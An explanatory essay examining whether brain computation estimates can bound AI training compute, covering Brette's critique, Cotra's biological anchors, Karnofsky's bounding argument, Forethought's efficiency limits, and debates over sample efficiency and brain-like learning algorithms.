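Brette thinks that biological models of neurons usually resemble the tent. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, for example, is a set of equations for how the voltage across a neuron's membrane changes. A computer can solve them with the Runge–Kutta method, which advances the voltage in small time steps, but the voltage in a living cell doesn't change in those steps. Brette argues that anyone who claims the brain runs algorithms has to identify the elementary operations in the brain itself.

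Without such operations, there is nothing in the brain to count, and any total counts only the operations of a simulation. Suppose a program simulates the Sun and eight planets for a year using the usual form of the Runge–Kutta method, which calculates the forces four times per step. There are 36 pairs of bodies, and each pair might need 20 arithmetic operations. With one step per day, the program performs about a million operations. With one step per hour, it performs about 25 million. The planets' actual motion is the same in both cases, so it would be odd to attribute either number to the planets themselves.

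Estimates for the brain vary in the same way, but far more widely. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's figures for emulating one brain at three levels of detail: 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The highest is ten million times the lowest. If we instead count the sums a person can do on paper, the brain performs well below 1 FLOP/s, because multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes most people minutes. These figures don't contradict one another, because each belongs to a different description of the brain, but none is obviously the number of operations the brain performs.

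Some critics dispute that brains and machines perform the same kind of operation. Their objection is a reason to doubt that the brain's FLOP/s is a physical property in the way that its mass is.

### Is the brain a computer?

Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who study both brains and machine learning, think that much of this dispute is about words. They argue that computer scientists use "computer" for any physical machinery that could in theory compute every function that some algorithm can compute. By that definition a brain is a computer, unlike a thrown ball, which "computes" only its own path. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, given enough time, and neural circuits can probably do at least as much as artificial networks. Richards and Lillicrap agree that the brain isn't a computer if the word means a device that works through its inputs one step at a time,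 like a laptop.

Brette replies that something isn't a computer just because it could in theory compute any function. A large pile of electronic components could do that too if somebody wired it up correctly, but nobody calls the pile a computer, because there is no way to give it instructions. He accepts that an educated person can follow a program, but argues that a cat can't program itself to play chess, even if an imaginary engineer could rewire its brain to do so.

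Whether the brain is literally a computer matters surprisingly little for the comparison with AI. Even if Richards and Lillicrap are right that it is, that doesn't tell us how many operations it performs, because the same function can take very different amounts of work. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a better method takes about 20 million. Knowing that a system can sort, or even that it can compute anything at all, doesn't reveal how many steps it uses. Richards and Lillicrap also agree with Brette that being able to simulate something on a computer doesn't make it a computer, so they would not treat the simulation's steps as the brain's own.

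Brette's more recent *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from a book published in 2026, raises a difficulty for the lifetime total in particular. He argues that the modeller draws the line between a model's parameters, which stay fixed while it runs, and its variables, which change. The brain has no such division, he argues, because synaptic weights keep changing as it works. Machine learning does have one, between training and running. Cotra multiplies the brain's rate by 32 years, so her total includes everything the brain did in that time, whether or not it learned from it, while a training total covers only the computation used to adjust the model.

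Carlsmith avoids much of the problem by asking how much computation would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. One method in his study for Open Philanthropy estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain in enough detail to do this. The tasks therefore determine how detailed the model must be. If a coarse model performs as well as a brain, the finer details don't matter, however many operations it would take to simulate them.

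Brette also questions whether algorithms are sufficient, saying it isn't obvious that they can capture behaviour entirely. Carlsmith, Moravec and Cotra all assume that they can. Each time a program learns to do a task well, this doubt becomes weaker for that task, however the brain performs it.

Even if one accepts the premise, nobody knows how much detail is enough. Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, but that limit is a million times his central figure of 10¹⁵. If the coarsest of Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels were necessary, the brain's rate would be 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and the plain lifetime total would rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. That increase is as large as the margin Cotra added because machines learn less efficiently than children.

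## The case for using the comparison only as a loose bound

An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand may still indicate how much computation would probably be enough for a training run, even though it is a poor guide to how much the run will need. Karnofsky takes this position in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's forecast, but still bases much of his view of AI's timing on it.

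### Bounding and pinpointing

Karnofsky uses climate modelling, as he understands it, as an example of trying to pinpoint an outcome. Modellers estimate each major factor that could make the future warmer or cooler and combine them into a predicted temperature. They may get it wrong, but they don't knowingly leave out anything large. Cotra knowingly leaves out something large, because she dates transformative AI by when developers could afford to train one huge model by trial and error. Karnofsky thinks transformative AI will almost certainly not arrive that way. He expects narrow systems to prove useful, attract money and data, and take on broader work, until some combination of them can automate enough of science and technology to transform the world.

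Cotra's date can still serve as an upper limit. Suppose a crude method would work with some very large amount of computation, which developers will be able to afford in 2060. Transformative AI can come earlier if somebody finds a method that needs less computation, and otherwise developers can use the crude one. The argument holds even if nobody uses the crude method, as long as it is available. Epoch AI calls Cotra's route unusually "brute-force" and says one could therefore treat its date as a "soft upper bound".

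Yudkowsky's objection that researchers will switch methods is much weaker when the comparison is used only as a loose bound, because switching to a method that needs less compute would only make advanced AI arrive earlier. His doubt that the crude method would work at all remains just as serious.

Karnofsky expresses his bounds as probabilities that transformative AI will exist by a given year. For each year, he gives a range, and he would struggle to understand the reasoning of someone whose estimate fell outside it.

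| By the year | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford arguably the biggest training runs anyone could imagine needing. They would also have had 40 years to deal with other obstacles. By 2100 they could afford as many operations as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky can imagine how transformative AI might arrive by 2036, but every scenario he has heard needs several uncertain things to go right.

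These bounds are very loose. Karnofsky leaves a one in three chance that transformative AI will still not exist in 2100. He also lowers his estimate for 2060 for a reason unrelated to biology. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then, which on most topics would mean a probability of 60 to 65 per cent, but he puts it at 50 because he thinks the burden of proof is on people who make such claims.

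### What Cotra claimed for her estimates

Cotra, who released her report as a work in progress, did not claim that her forecast of transformative AI (TAI) depends entirely on the machine learning methods of 2020, although Yudkowsky's dialogue gives that impression. She wrote that the analysis could be useful "even if TAI is produced through a very different path", and that by the time one route is affordable, "it is plausible that somebody develops it through that route or any cheaper route". Her model estimates when the computation for one route would become affordable, and she wrote that it "is not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI".

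Factors she left out could move the date either way. In the interview with Filan, she says that AI might come sooner if several specialised models together transformed the economy before anyone could train a single model that would. It might come later if developers had the computation but lacked the data. In her report, she expected her model to give too high a probability for a date as near as 2025, because a few years is too short to build datasets, test systems thoroughly and satisfy regulators. She expected it to give too low a probability for 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

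If Cotra had left out only routes that need less computing, all her probabilities would be too low, and her median date would be the kind of limit Karnofsky wants. Some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that the probabilities were too low. Cotra found this unclear once she considered the possible delays, and chose to read the result as "a rough central estimate for when TAI will be developed". She admitted that she was mentally combining many considerations that a more principled analysis would handle separately.

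Using the comparison to produce a central estimate gives up the main advantage of a bound. If AI arrives in 2030, a forecast of "probably by 2050" will have been right, but a central estimate of 2050 will have been twenty years off. A central estimate is accurate only if the shortcuts and obstacles it leaves out roughly cancel, and Cotra had no measurement of either. Yudkowsky's dialogue correctly treats 2050 as her median, and his objections apply to it in full. Karnofsky reads the comparison as a bound, which is a weaker claim and avoids some of those objections.

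### Testing the argument

The argument for an upper limit on training compute needs three premises.

1. The biological total includes everything that the biological process needed to produce human intelligence.
2. Human methods use computation at least as well as that process did.
3. Some method that people could carry out would work at all, given that much computation.

If all of these hold, the biological total is enough, and the true requirement is no higher.

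Both anchors' totals are incomplete. The lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP starts at birth, so it leaves out the evolution that shaped the newborn's brain. The evolutionary total of 10⁴¹ FLOP includes that evolution, but only from the first animals with neurons. Cotra told Filan that one could go back further but that she doesn't. Her total also covers only what happened inside nervous systems, while anyone repeating evolution on a computer would have to simulate the animals' surroundings too. The total may still be large enough, but with these omissions her method doesn't guarantee it.

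Human methods probably use computation better than evolution did. Cotra describes evolution as getting one piece of feedback per life, which is whether the animal reproduced, while a language model in training gets feedback on every token. Engineers can also find out why a design failed and change that part on purpose. Karnofsky, in his reply to Yudkowsky, says there is good reason to believe that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. The survey in which cameras did worse than eyes doesn't contradict him, because it compared finished products, not the searches that led to them.

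The same premise looks false when AI is compared with a child. The models that Cotra examined needed far more experience than people do. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, the research organisation Forethought predicts that the first AI to match humans at AI research will still generalise less well and need more examples, but will make up for this by thinking faster and running as many copies at once. The lifetime total is therefore not an upper limit on what engineers will need.

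Yudkowsky mainly disputes the premise that the method would work at all. When his stand-in for Cotra and her colleagues suggests that they have at least found a soft upper bound, he replies that they are assuming their kind of model can reach human intelligence. He called this assumption tentative and probably false, and expected scaled-up versions of GPT-3 to stop improving before long. Karnofsky doesn't think the exact GPT design would be enough either, but he considers something not too far from it a strong contender, especially with decades of further research, and calls a slightly modified version of the assumption "tentative and probably true". Comparison with the brain can't settle the disagreement, because the brain didn't get its intelligence from the training of an artificial network. Cotra assigns 10 per cent to "none of these" partly to allow for the chance that the assumption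 is false.

A training method that works in principle still needs data. One reader of Karnofsky's reply, who had worked on tests for language models, said that GPT-3's developers were lucky because huge amounts of text already existed for it to predict. Nobody knows what the equivalent would be for harder tasks. Another reader thought that money would solve this. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to produce data and training environments. The first reader answered that this works for things like translations and captioned videos, and that people think it works in general because they are judging from cases where somebody has already done it.

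Carrying out so many operations also takes time. Filan gave the example of 10³⁰ FLOP on computers that perform 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which would take 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. Cotra replied that much of the work can happen in parallel. A developer with 100 million examples might process 100,000 at a time and need only 1,000 steps in sequence, so adding machines would shorten the wait. She thought this would probably work for the low and middle anchors but was much less sure about the evolution anchor, which matters most for an upper limit.

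### Two searches with little in common

Some readers thought that Karnofsky had missed Yudkowsky's point. One argued that evolution and human researchers search for minds in fundamentally different ways and may not even look in the same places. On this view, we can't infer how much computation researchers will need from how much evolution used until somebody shows that the two are connected. Karnofsky answered that saying two processes are "very different" does not refute a guess that the later one "will require no more".

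The logic of his answer is sound. Suppose you have forgotten the four-digit code of a safe. Trying every code takes at most 10,000 attempts. A locksmith might listen to the mechanism instead, but 10,000 is still the most attempts anyone needs, because the locksmith can always give up listening and try the codes. The limit holds even if the two methods are nothing alike, as long as it is possible to try the codes. Nobody has a way to rerun evolution, so the limit for AI depends on whether people could carry out something equivalent if they had the computation.

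Another reader argued that evolution's search and AI research are related, because AI researchers take ideas from the brain, and a researcher who copied it completely would end up where evolution did, whatever route they had taken. That is a reason to take the size of the brain seriously. It gives much less support to using evolution's total computation, because someone copying a finished design doesn't repeat the search that produced it.

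An upper limit can also be correct but too high to be useful. One critic asked Karnofsky's defenders what would change in their argument if evolution had used vastly more computation than anyone thought, and suspected that nothing would. Programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster, but speedups of many orders of magnitude usually come from switching to a different kind of algorithm. The amount of computation the old algorithm needed is then a poor guide to how much the new one needs.

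Two replies argued that even a remote limit is informative. The first is a thought experiment in which governments worldwide ban any AI experiment that uses more than ten times as much computation as the largest so far. Somebody then proves that a hundred times as much is enough for human-level AI. Nobody may run an experiment that large, but everyone should now expect human-level AI sooner, because if a hundred times is enough, ten times might be too, at least after another decade of research. In the second reply, someone who knows only that the requirement lies within the next 20 orders of magnitude might give each of them a 5 per cent chance. If the limit were 40 orders of magnitude away, each would get 2.5 per cent, so the chance that the next few orders would be enough would halve.

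The story about the ban is convincing because researchers regularly find improvements of a factor of ten, but they don't regularly find improvements of a factor of ten trillion, the gap between the evolution anchor and the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸. Spreading the probability evenly is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else, which is how its proponent meant it. But forecasters know quite a lot about machine learning, and most of what they believe about 10²⁸ or 10³⁴ FLOP comes from that knowledge.

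### Which way each anchor bounds

The evolution anchor gives an upper limit, if the premises hold. The lifetime total also gives one, but only for someone who already has the ideal starting design. A system with everything a baby inherits can learn what an adult knows within about 10²⁴ FLOP, so training from the ideal design would need no more than that. Cotra told Filan that the lifetime hypothesis applies if researchers can "write down the baby's development algorithm", which nobody knows how to do.

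Training a human-level system could take less than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the figure shouldn't also be used as a lower limit. The first such systems may need more because they learn less efficiently than children. But that depends on how good engineers are, and nothing in the biology prevents them from doing better than a brain, as Yudkowsky expects them to.

The neural network anchors rely on trends in machine learning as well as biology, so any bounds they give don't come from biology alone. Cotra's medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is an upper limit on the compute needed if such a model would work. It is also a lower limit only if nobody finds a method that needs less compute.

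Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, uses the lifetime total for something it can support, a lower bound on how much more efficient training software could become. It assumes that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, based on a step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a human brain, training GPT-6 would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than growing up, so software could improve by at least that much.

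Forethought then adds four to ten orders of magnitude because a human upbringing is far from ideal training. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, they have to share what they know through language, and their brains must also meet the body's needs. This brings the total to between 9 and 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The first five orders of magnitude are the difference between two uncertain numbers. If the brain's rate is a hundred times higher than assumed, that gap shrinks to three. The other seven are mostly judgement. Forethought is also asking how good software could become, so it doesn't have to count the effort of finding that software. The twelve orders of magnitude of possible improvement are therefore little help in forecasting how soon anyone will achieve them.

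### Seventeen orders of magnitude

The plain lifetime total and the evolutionary total are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and some critics doubt that such a wide range is worth publishing. One of them recalled having to forecast in 2015 how large the market for carbon fibre in cars would be in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. Even though that range was far narrower, the analyst left the number out, explained why, and instead drew a flowchart of what might happen.

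A span of 17 orders of magnitude looks narrower in years, because computing has grown exponentially. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the computation available for training has recently grown 3.6-fold a year, which would cover that span in about 31 years. Effective FLOP has grown 10.7-fold a year, which would cover it in about 17 years. Growth may slow, though, and at 1.5-fold a year it would take about 97 years.

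Hardware alone might never reach the evolutionary total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Forethought estimates that better chips could add about six orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, and that making more of them could add about five if they ran on energy captured on Earth. Scaled up by both, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would reach 10³⁷, a ten-thousandth of the evolutionary total, unless it also used a larger share of the world's chips or went on for much longer. If these limits are about right, developers will reach the equivalent of 10⁴¹ FLOP only with better software or energy collected in space. If they never reach it, the evolutionary total sets no limit on the date.

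*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the one with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. A critic of that review argued that extremes can cancel out and still cast doubt on the rest of a forecast, as they would if an economist's growth forecast included the return of Christ, which abolishes work, at one end and helpful aliens at the other. This objection holds if the highest anchor, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is a guess at what AI will need, but not if it is a ceiling, since nobody expects to end up at the ceiling. Cotra used it in both ways, as one of her weighted hypotheses and as a figure that the requirement was unlikely to exceed.

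The range does count against two confident positions. Cotra told Filan that many people she met thought either that human-level AI could arrive any day, because a computer as powerful as a brain was already cheap, or that deep learning could never produce it and the wait would be something like 70 years. Under her anchors, training could take far more computation than running one brain without putting AI many decades away. Anyone who accepts the upper limit and expects computing to keep growing at roughly its recent pace would also find it hard to defend a wait of several centuries.

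But the range is too wide to settle most questions a developer or regulator would have, such as whether the next training run will be enough. Requirements of 10²⁸ and 10³⁸ FLOP both lie well inside it, and if training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it would reach the second 18 years after the first.

Even a loose bound is enough for some decisions. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether the chance of transformative AI arriving within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of per cent. If so, it would spend more on AI risk and could direct the money at the institutions and techniques that would probably be involved. Cotra told Filan that if there had been no plausible story for the next 30 years, slower projects such as work with high school students would have become more attractive. An upper limit contributes little to this choice, though, because it gives no reason to prefer 10²⁷ FLOP to 10³⁹.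 That depends largely on how efficiently machines can learn.

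## Whether the cost of learning carries over from brains to machines

Even if everyone agreed that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to run a human mind, they still wouldn't know how much computation it takes to train one. One way to estimate this is to consider a model with 10¹⁴ parameters, one for each synapse at the low end of Carlsmith's range, trained on 10⁹ tokens. That is a generous count of the words a person meets while growing up, since a 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. By the rule of thumb for language models, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which comes to 6 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁹, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

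This is close to the lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP. A billion tokens over 32 years is about one token per second, so both calculations multiply a brain-sized amount of computation per second by a billion seconds.

But language models don't learn well from so little text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues measured how a language model's error falls as its parameters and training tokens increase. Their "Chinchilla" study gave developers the guideline that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. A model with 10¹⁴ parameters would then need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take a person about 18 million years of nonstop reading. Training would require 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

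Following the guideline multiplies the compute needed for training by two million. The whole increase comes from the extra data, since the model's size and its computation per token stay the same. But twenty tokens per parameter is a guideline for using compute efficiently, and a model can be trained on fewer.

### How long feedback takes

For her neural network anchors, Cotra estimates the data requirement with a formula:

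training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a reader). H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds in one training example. Each example has to last until the model gets feedback. P is the number of parameters, and the model needs K × P^α examples. To illustrate, Cotra sets K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, so a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6 × 10¹⁴ examples, or about two per parameter.

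If F is 10¹⁶ and each example lasts one second, training takes about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is close to the result of the 20-token guideline. Training takes 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP if each example lasts an hour, and 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP if each lasts a year.

Cotra worries that horizons could be long because she thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as a person, and the standard training procedure is far less efficient than that. The procedure had also not improved dramatically in decades of use, so she doubts that researchers will write a better one by hand. She expects them to use it to search for a model that itself learns fast, an approach called meta-learning. Researchers can only tell which of two candidates learns faster by letting both learn something, which may take a long time. Natural selection compared animals about once a generation, which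 for most of our ancestors meant months or years. Cotra calls a horizon of that length a "naive" default.

The model that learns unfamiliar games, which Cotra used to test the genome anchor, costs much more to train under this formula. If it has the 3 × 10⁹ parameters typical of a network that size, and examples still last an hour, training takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at an optimistic price for 2020. Given that cost, she didn't find it surprising that nobody had built such a model.

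Cotra also lists ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a step they expect to help later, as parents praise a child for brushing their teeth. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a hard decision, and then train the model to reach the same decision directly. Some skills carry over from short tasks to long ones without extra training. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic from small numbers should be able to add large ones.

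A skill that takes a long time to test may be very simple. Cotra imagines a program that controls a body with many joints and is rewarded only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move is complicated, but the program can check each attempt at once, while learning to go left means learning a single fact that takes 10,000 steps to check. She suggests that the effective horizon may be a weighted average of these checking times. If the program needs a million examples to learn to move and a hundred to learn the direction, the average is about two steps. Something like this may have happened with OpenAI's Dota program. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but the program played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

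Evidence since 2020 favours the shorter horizons. When Cotra wrote, she knew of no strong demonstration of a model learning, while in use, something that takes a person more than a few minutes to learn. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes current language models that use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once. Much of their training was next-token prediction, which has about the shortest possible horizon. Learning a profession takes much longer than reading a manual, so the longer horizons may still apply to some kinds of work.

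### Backpropagation and the brain

Developers train nearly all artificial neural networks by backpropagation. The network produces an output, and a formula measures the error. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and calculates how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the error. An optimiser, most often Adam, moves each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error.

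A synapse changes largely in response to what happens near it, including the activity of the two neurons it joins and the spread of chemicals such as dopamine through the surrounding tissue. Nobody knows how these local changes together enable a person to learn to read.

According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the brain almost certainly doesn't use backpropagation. The error signal would have to travel back through connections whose strengths match those of the forward connections, and neurons have no obvious way to keep them matched. The network would also have to alternate between forward and backward phases and update many layers in sync.

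A learning rule that differs from backpropagation is not necessarily better. Researchers have proposed many rules that neurons could plausibly carry out, but so far none matches backpropagation with Adam on the largest training jobs. Some have to run the network repeatedly before each update, others need a second network alongside the main one, and others work less well as the network grows. The comparison somewhat favors backpropagation, because these rules suit slow, noisy tissue but are tested on chips that engineers have spent years adapting to backpropagation. It also covers only the rules people have thought of, which may not include the one the brain uses.

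Cotra suggests that people may learn faster because they can reason about what to learn from a piece of information. Someone who hears that a colleague has moved to another city can immediately change every plan that involved meeting in the old one. Backpropagation, by contrast, makes the same kind of small adjustment for every example. If this explains the difference, human efficiency comes from what an already capable mind does with new information rather than from the rule that changes synapses, and a machine might acquire that ability through ordinary training. Karnofsky similarly wouldn't expect a simple network with random starting weights to learn like a person, but thinks a network could become able to after extensive training.

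### What a child takes in besides words

A count of a billion tokens leaves out most of what a child experiences. A child hears words while also taking in sights, other sounds, touch and the feel of its own movements, and already knows about animals and stripes when it hears "zebra". A model trained only on text has to learn what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra".

A reader of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* tried to put an upper limit on this extra data. If the senses gather 10⁹ bits a second, a young adult who has been awake for 4 × 10⁸ seconds has received 4 × 10¹⁷ bits. A large language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of text, at about 17 bits each, has received 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the young adult has received about 800 times as much data as the model, so humans do not learn from less data than models do.

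Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, doubts that the count of sensory bits means much. He recalls that more than 99 per cent of those bits are visual, yet people who are blind from birth, and even people who are both deaf and blind, are about as clever as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. This is evidence against the idea that the quantity of sensory data makes people intelligent. What people do with their senses may matter more. Another reader pointed out that people seek out the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a language model in its main phase of training is trained on whatever text comes next.

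Leaving out sights and sounds distorts a comparison of word counts more than a comparison of FLOP, because the brain's lifetime FLOP total already includes processing them.

### Evolution as pretraining

The lifetime total leaves out evolution's contribution to the newborn brain. Machine-learning researchers sometimes call this contribution pretraining, after the long first phase in which a language model is trained on its corpus. On this view, a human is a pretrained model, so it is unfair to compare one with a network that starts from random weights.

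People depend on what they already know. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* recounts a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed familiar cues from a simple platform game by drawing meaningful objects as plain blocks, hiding which surfaces and ladders players could use, and turning the whole game on its side. When they masked the main visual cues for objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under two, and many resorted to memorising moves. On a smaller, related game, a learning program did about as well without most of the cues, because it had never relied on them.

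The experiment doesn't show whether the players inherited their knowledge or learned it, since all of them had human genes and had grown up learning about the world. If children learn that ladders are for climbing, the lifetime anchor already includes the computation needed to acquire that knowledge, but if they inherit it, the anchor leaves that computation out.

The size of the genome limits how much newborns can inherit. Its 750 million bytes could hold 375 million 16-bit parameters, a quarter of the number in GPT-2, and only part of the genome concerns the brain. Even the whole genome comes to only 0.00006 bits for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, while specifying which of 86 billion neurons a connection leads to takes about 36 bits. Evolution therefore can't have given newborns a trained network with a value for every connection, like the ones developers release.

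A genome can hold a procedure for growing and teaching a network. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The cortex has some 100 million repeating units of the same general design. Byrnes adds that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that people with the same brain design later invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no straightforward connection to anything people did on the African savannah. If he is right, most of what an adult can do comes from learning after birth.

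The procedure may still contain valuable instructions about what to learn. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a scientist proposes that evolution built many specific measures of success into the brain, each training a part of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. Byrnes likewise divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In machines, a simple reward for novelty helped the game-playing program Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a common test. These include *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring and where earlier programs had failed. However, Byrnes doesn't think that innate rewards explain most of the gap between people and machines.

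Evolution may also have needed a long search to find the contents of even a small genome. The prime factors of a 250-digit number fit on a few lines of print, but finding them can occupy a large computer cluster for months. Developers can avoid that kind of search if they can copy the brain's drives and learning rule from neuroscience or think of good substitutes. Otherwise they have to do at least part of the search themselves, and the lifetime total doesn't include that computation.

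### Saving data by spending compute

Developers have had little reason to make their models learn from less data. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, pointed out that experience in game benchmarks is often so easy to generate that better results needn't mean programs learn from fewer attempts. Internet text has been abundant too. Part of the gap between how much data machines and people need may therefore reflect which resources developers chose to conserve.

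Programs have improved a great deal on tasks where researchers limit their experience. The Atari 100K benchmark allows a program 100,000 steps, about two hours of play. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, reported superhuman performance on it, achieved partly with larger networks. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. Its average score was 2.43 and its median 1.29, where 1 is the human baseline, though it still did badly on some games that require long exploration. In 2025 Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the game. It did much better than earlier methods that used a hundred times as much data.

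The measured gains for language are smaller. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that training a model on the same text up to four times helps almost as much as training it on an equal amount of new text. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of related documents and used it to generate new documents for the corpus. This gave up to about 60 per cent of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to predict grid patterns that followed simple hidden rules and contained no language. The model then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. A current model is trained on at least 100,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard, so these methods close only a small part of the gap.

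Many of the methods also save data by using more compute. Suppose the model with 10¹⁴ parameters went over its billion tokens a thousand times, by rereading them or by practising on imagined variations. It would need no more data than a person, but training would take 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 600 times the plain lifetime total.

Byrnes makes the same point about AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero. If someone showed that it needed only 100 of its 40 million practice games to learn the rules, and could have played the rest "in its head", he would still regard 40 million as the number that matters for understanding the program. People replay things in their heads too, but they mostly aren't attending to anything else while they do, so the lifetime total already includes that time. A machine can therefore match human data efficiency and remain far from human compute efficiency, and a forecast of training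 compute depends on compute efficiency.

The brain's size may explain some of the difference, because larger models need less data to reach the same error. The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models. But the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted gives a model's error as the sum of a constant, a term that shrinks as parameters increase, and a term that shrinks as tokens increase. Even a model of unlimited size would keep all the error that comes from having read only a billion tokens. If the formula held for brains, an advantage of 15 to one in size couldn't make up for a shortage of 100,000 to one in words. It may well not hold, since a synapse is not a parameter and the researchers fitted the formula to far smaller models with far more data per parameter.

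Many of these explanations can apply at once, as in driving. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles without a human driver. But the teenager has already spent nearly two decades seeing and moving. The network that steers a Tesla has to fit on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits it to roughly 32 billion parameters. The brain has more than a thousand times as many synapses.

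Byrnes agrees that the raw comparison is unfair, but he thinks a fair one would also favour the brain. He argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author replied that there was a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but nobody has run either experiment.

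### If machines come to learn as brains do

Cotra assumed in her estimates that developers would keep training networks roughly as they did in 2020. In 2021 Byrnes asked what would follow if they didn't. He supposed that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and that people can understand this algorithm although nobody does yet. He also supposed that somebody will work it out before another method produces transformative AI. A reader objected that most of the argument depends on these assumptions. Byrnes answered that he was arguing only for what follows from them.

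Under his assumptions, Cotra's main reasons for distrusting the lifetime anchor no longer apply. The trends that imply a need for 10³⁰ FLOP or more come from deep networks, and a different algorithm could follow different trends. Cotra also argued that if training took so little computation, some company would already have done it, but no company can run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. A machine that learned by the brain's method from similar experience should need about as much of it as a person does.

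Byrnes also rejects the factor of a thousand that Cotra added to account for engineers usually doing worse than nature. He argues that Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need to do the brain's work, so the extra factor counts the engineers' disadvantage twice. He expects the factor to fall below one once people have had a few years to improve the programs. For example, a brain might use a ring of 30 neurons to produce a steady rhythm. A simulation would have to follow all of them, but a programmer can replace the ring with one line of code for a sine wave. The double-counting objection works only if the 10¹⁵ covers changing the synapses as well as using them. If it does, Byrnes has a good case for starting from the plain lifetime total, about 10²⁴ FLOP.

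He concluded that training might cost less than $10 million, and that developers might achieve this within ten years of understanding the algorithm. He called both plausible, meaning he gave each a probability above 25 per cent.

In *Foom & Doom 1* he expects the different algorithm that he had earlier only supposed. He thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence in his demanding sense, which includes founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He guesses that the algorithm that does reach it will need about one gaming graphics card, even for training, and a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his guess comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the plain lifetime total. Spread over a billion seconds, that is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.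 Ten current data-centre chips, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, could perform that many operations in a little over three weeks.

Byrnes bases the guess mainly on his view of how much computation the brain does, and only partly on how little data people need. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of a gaming graphics card.

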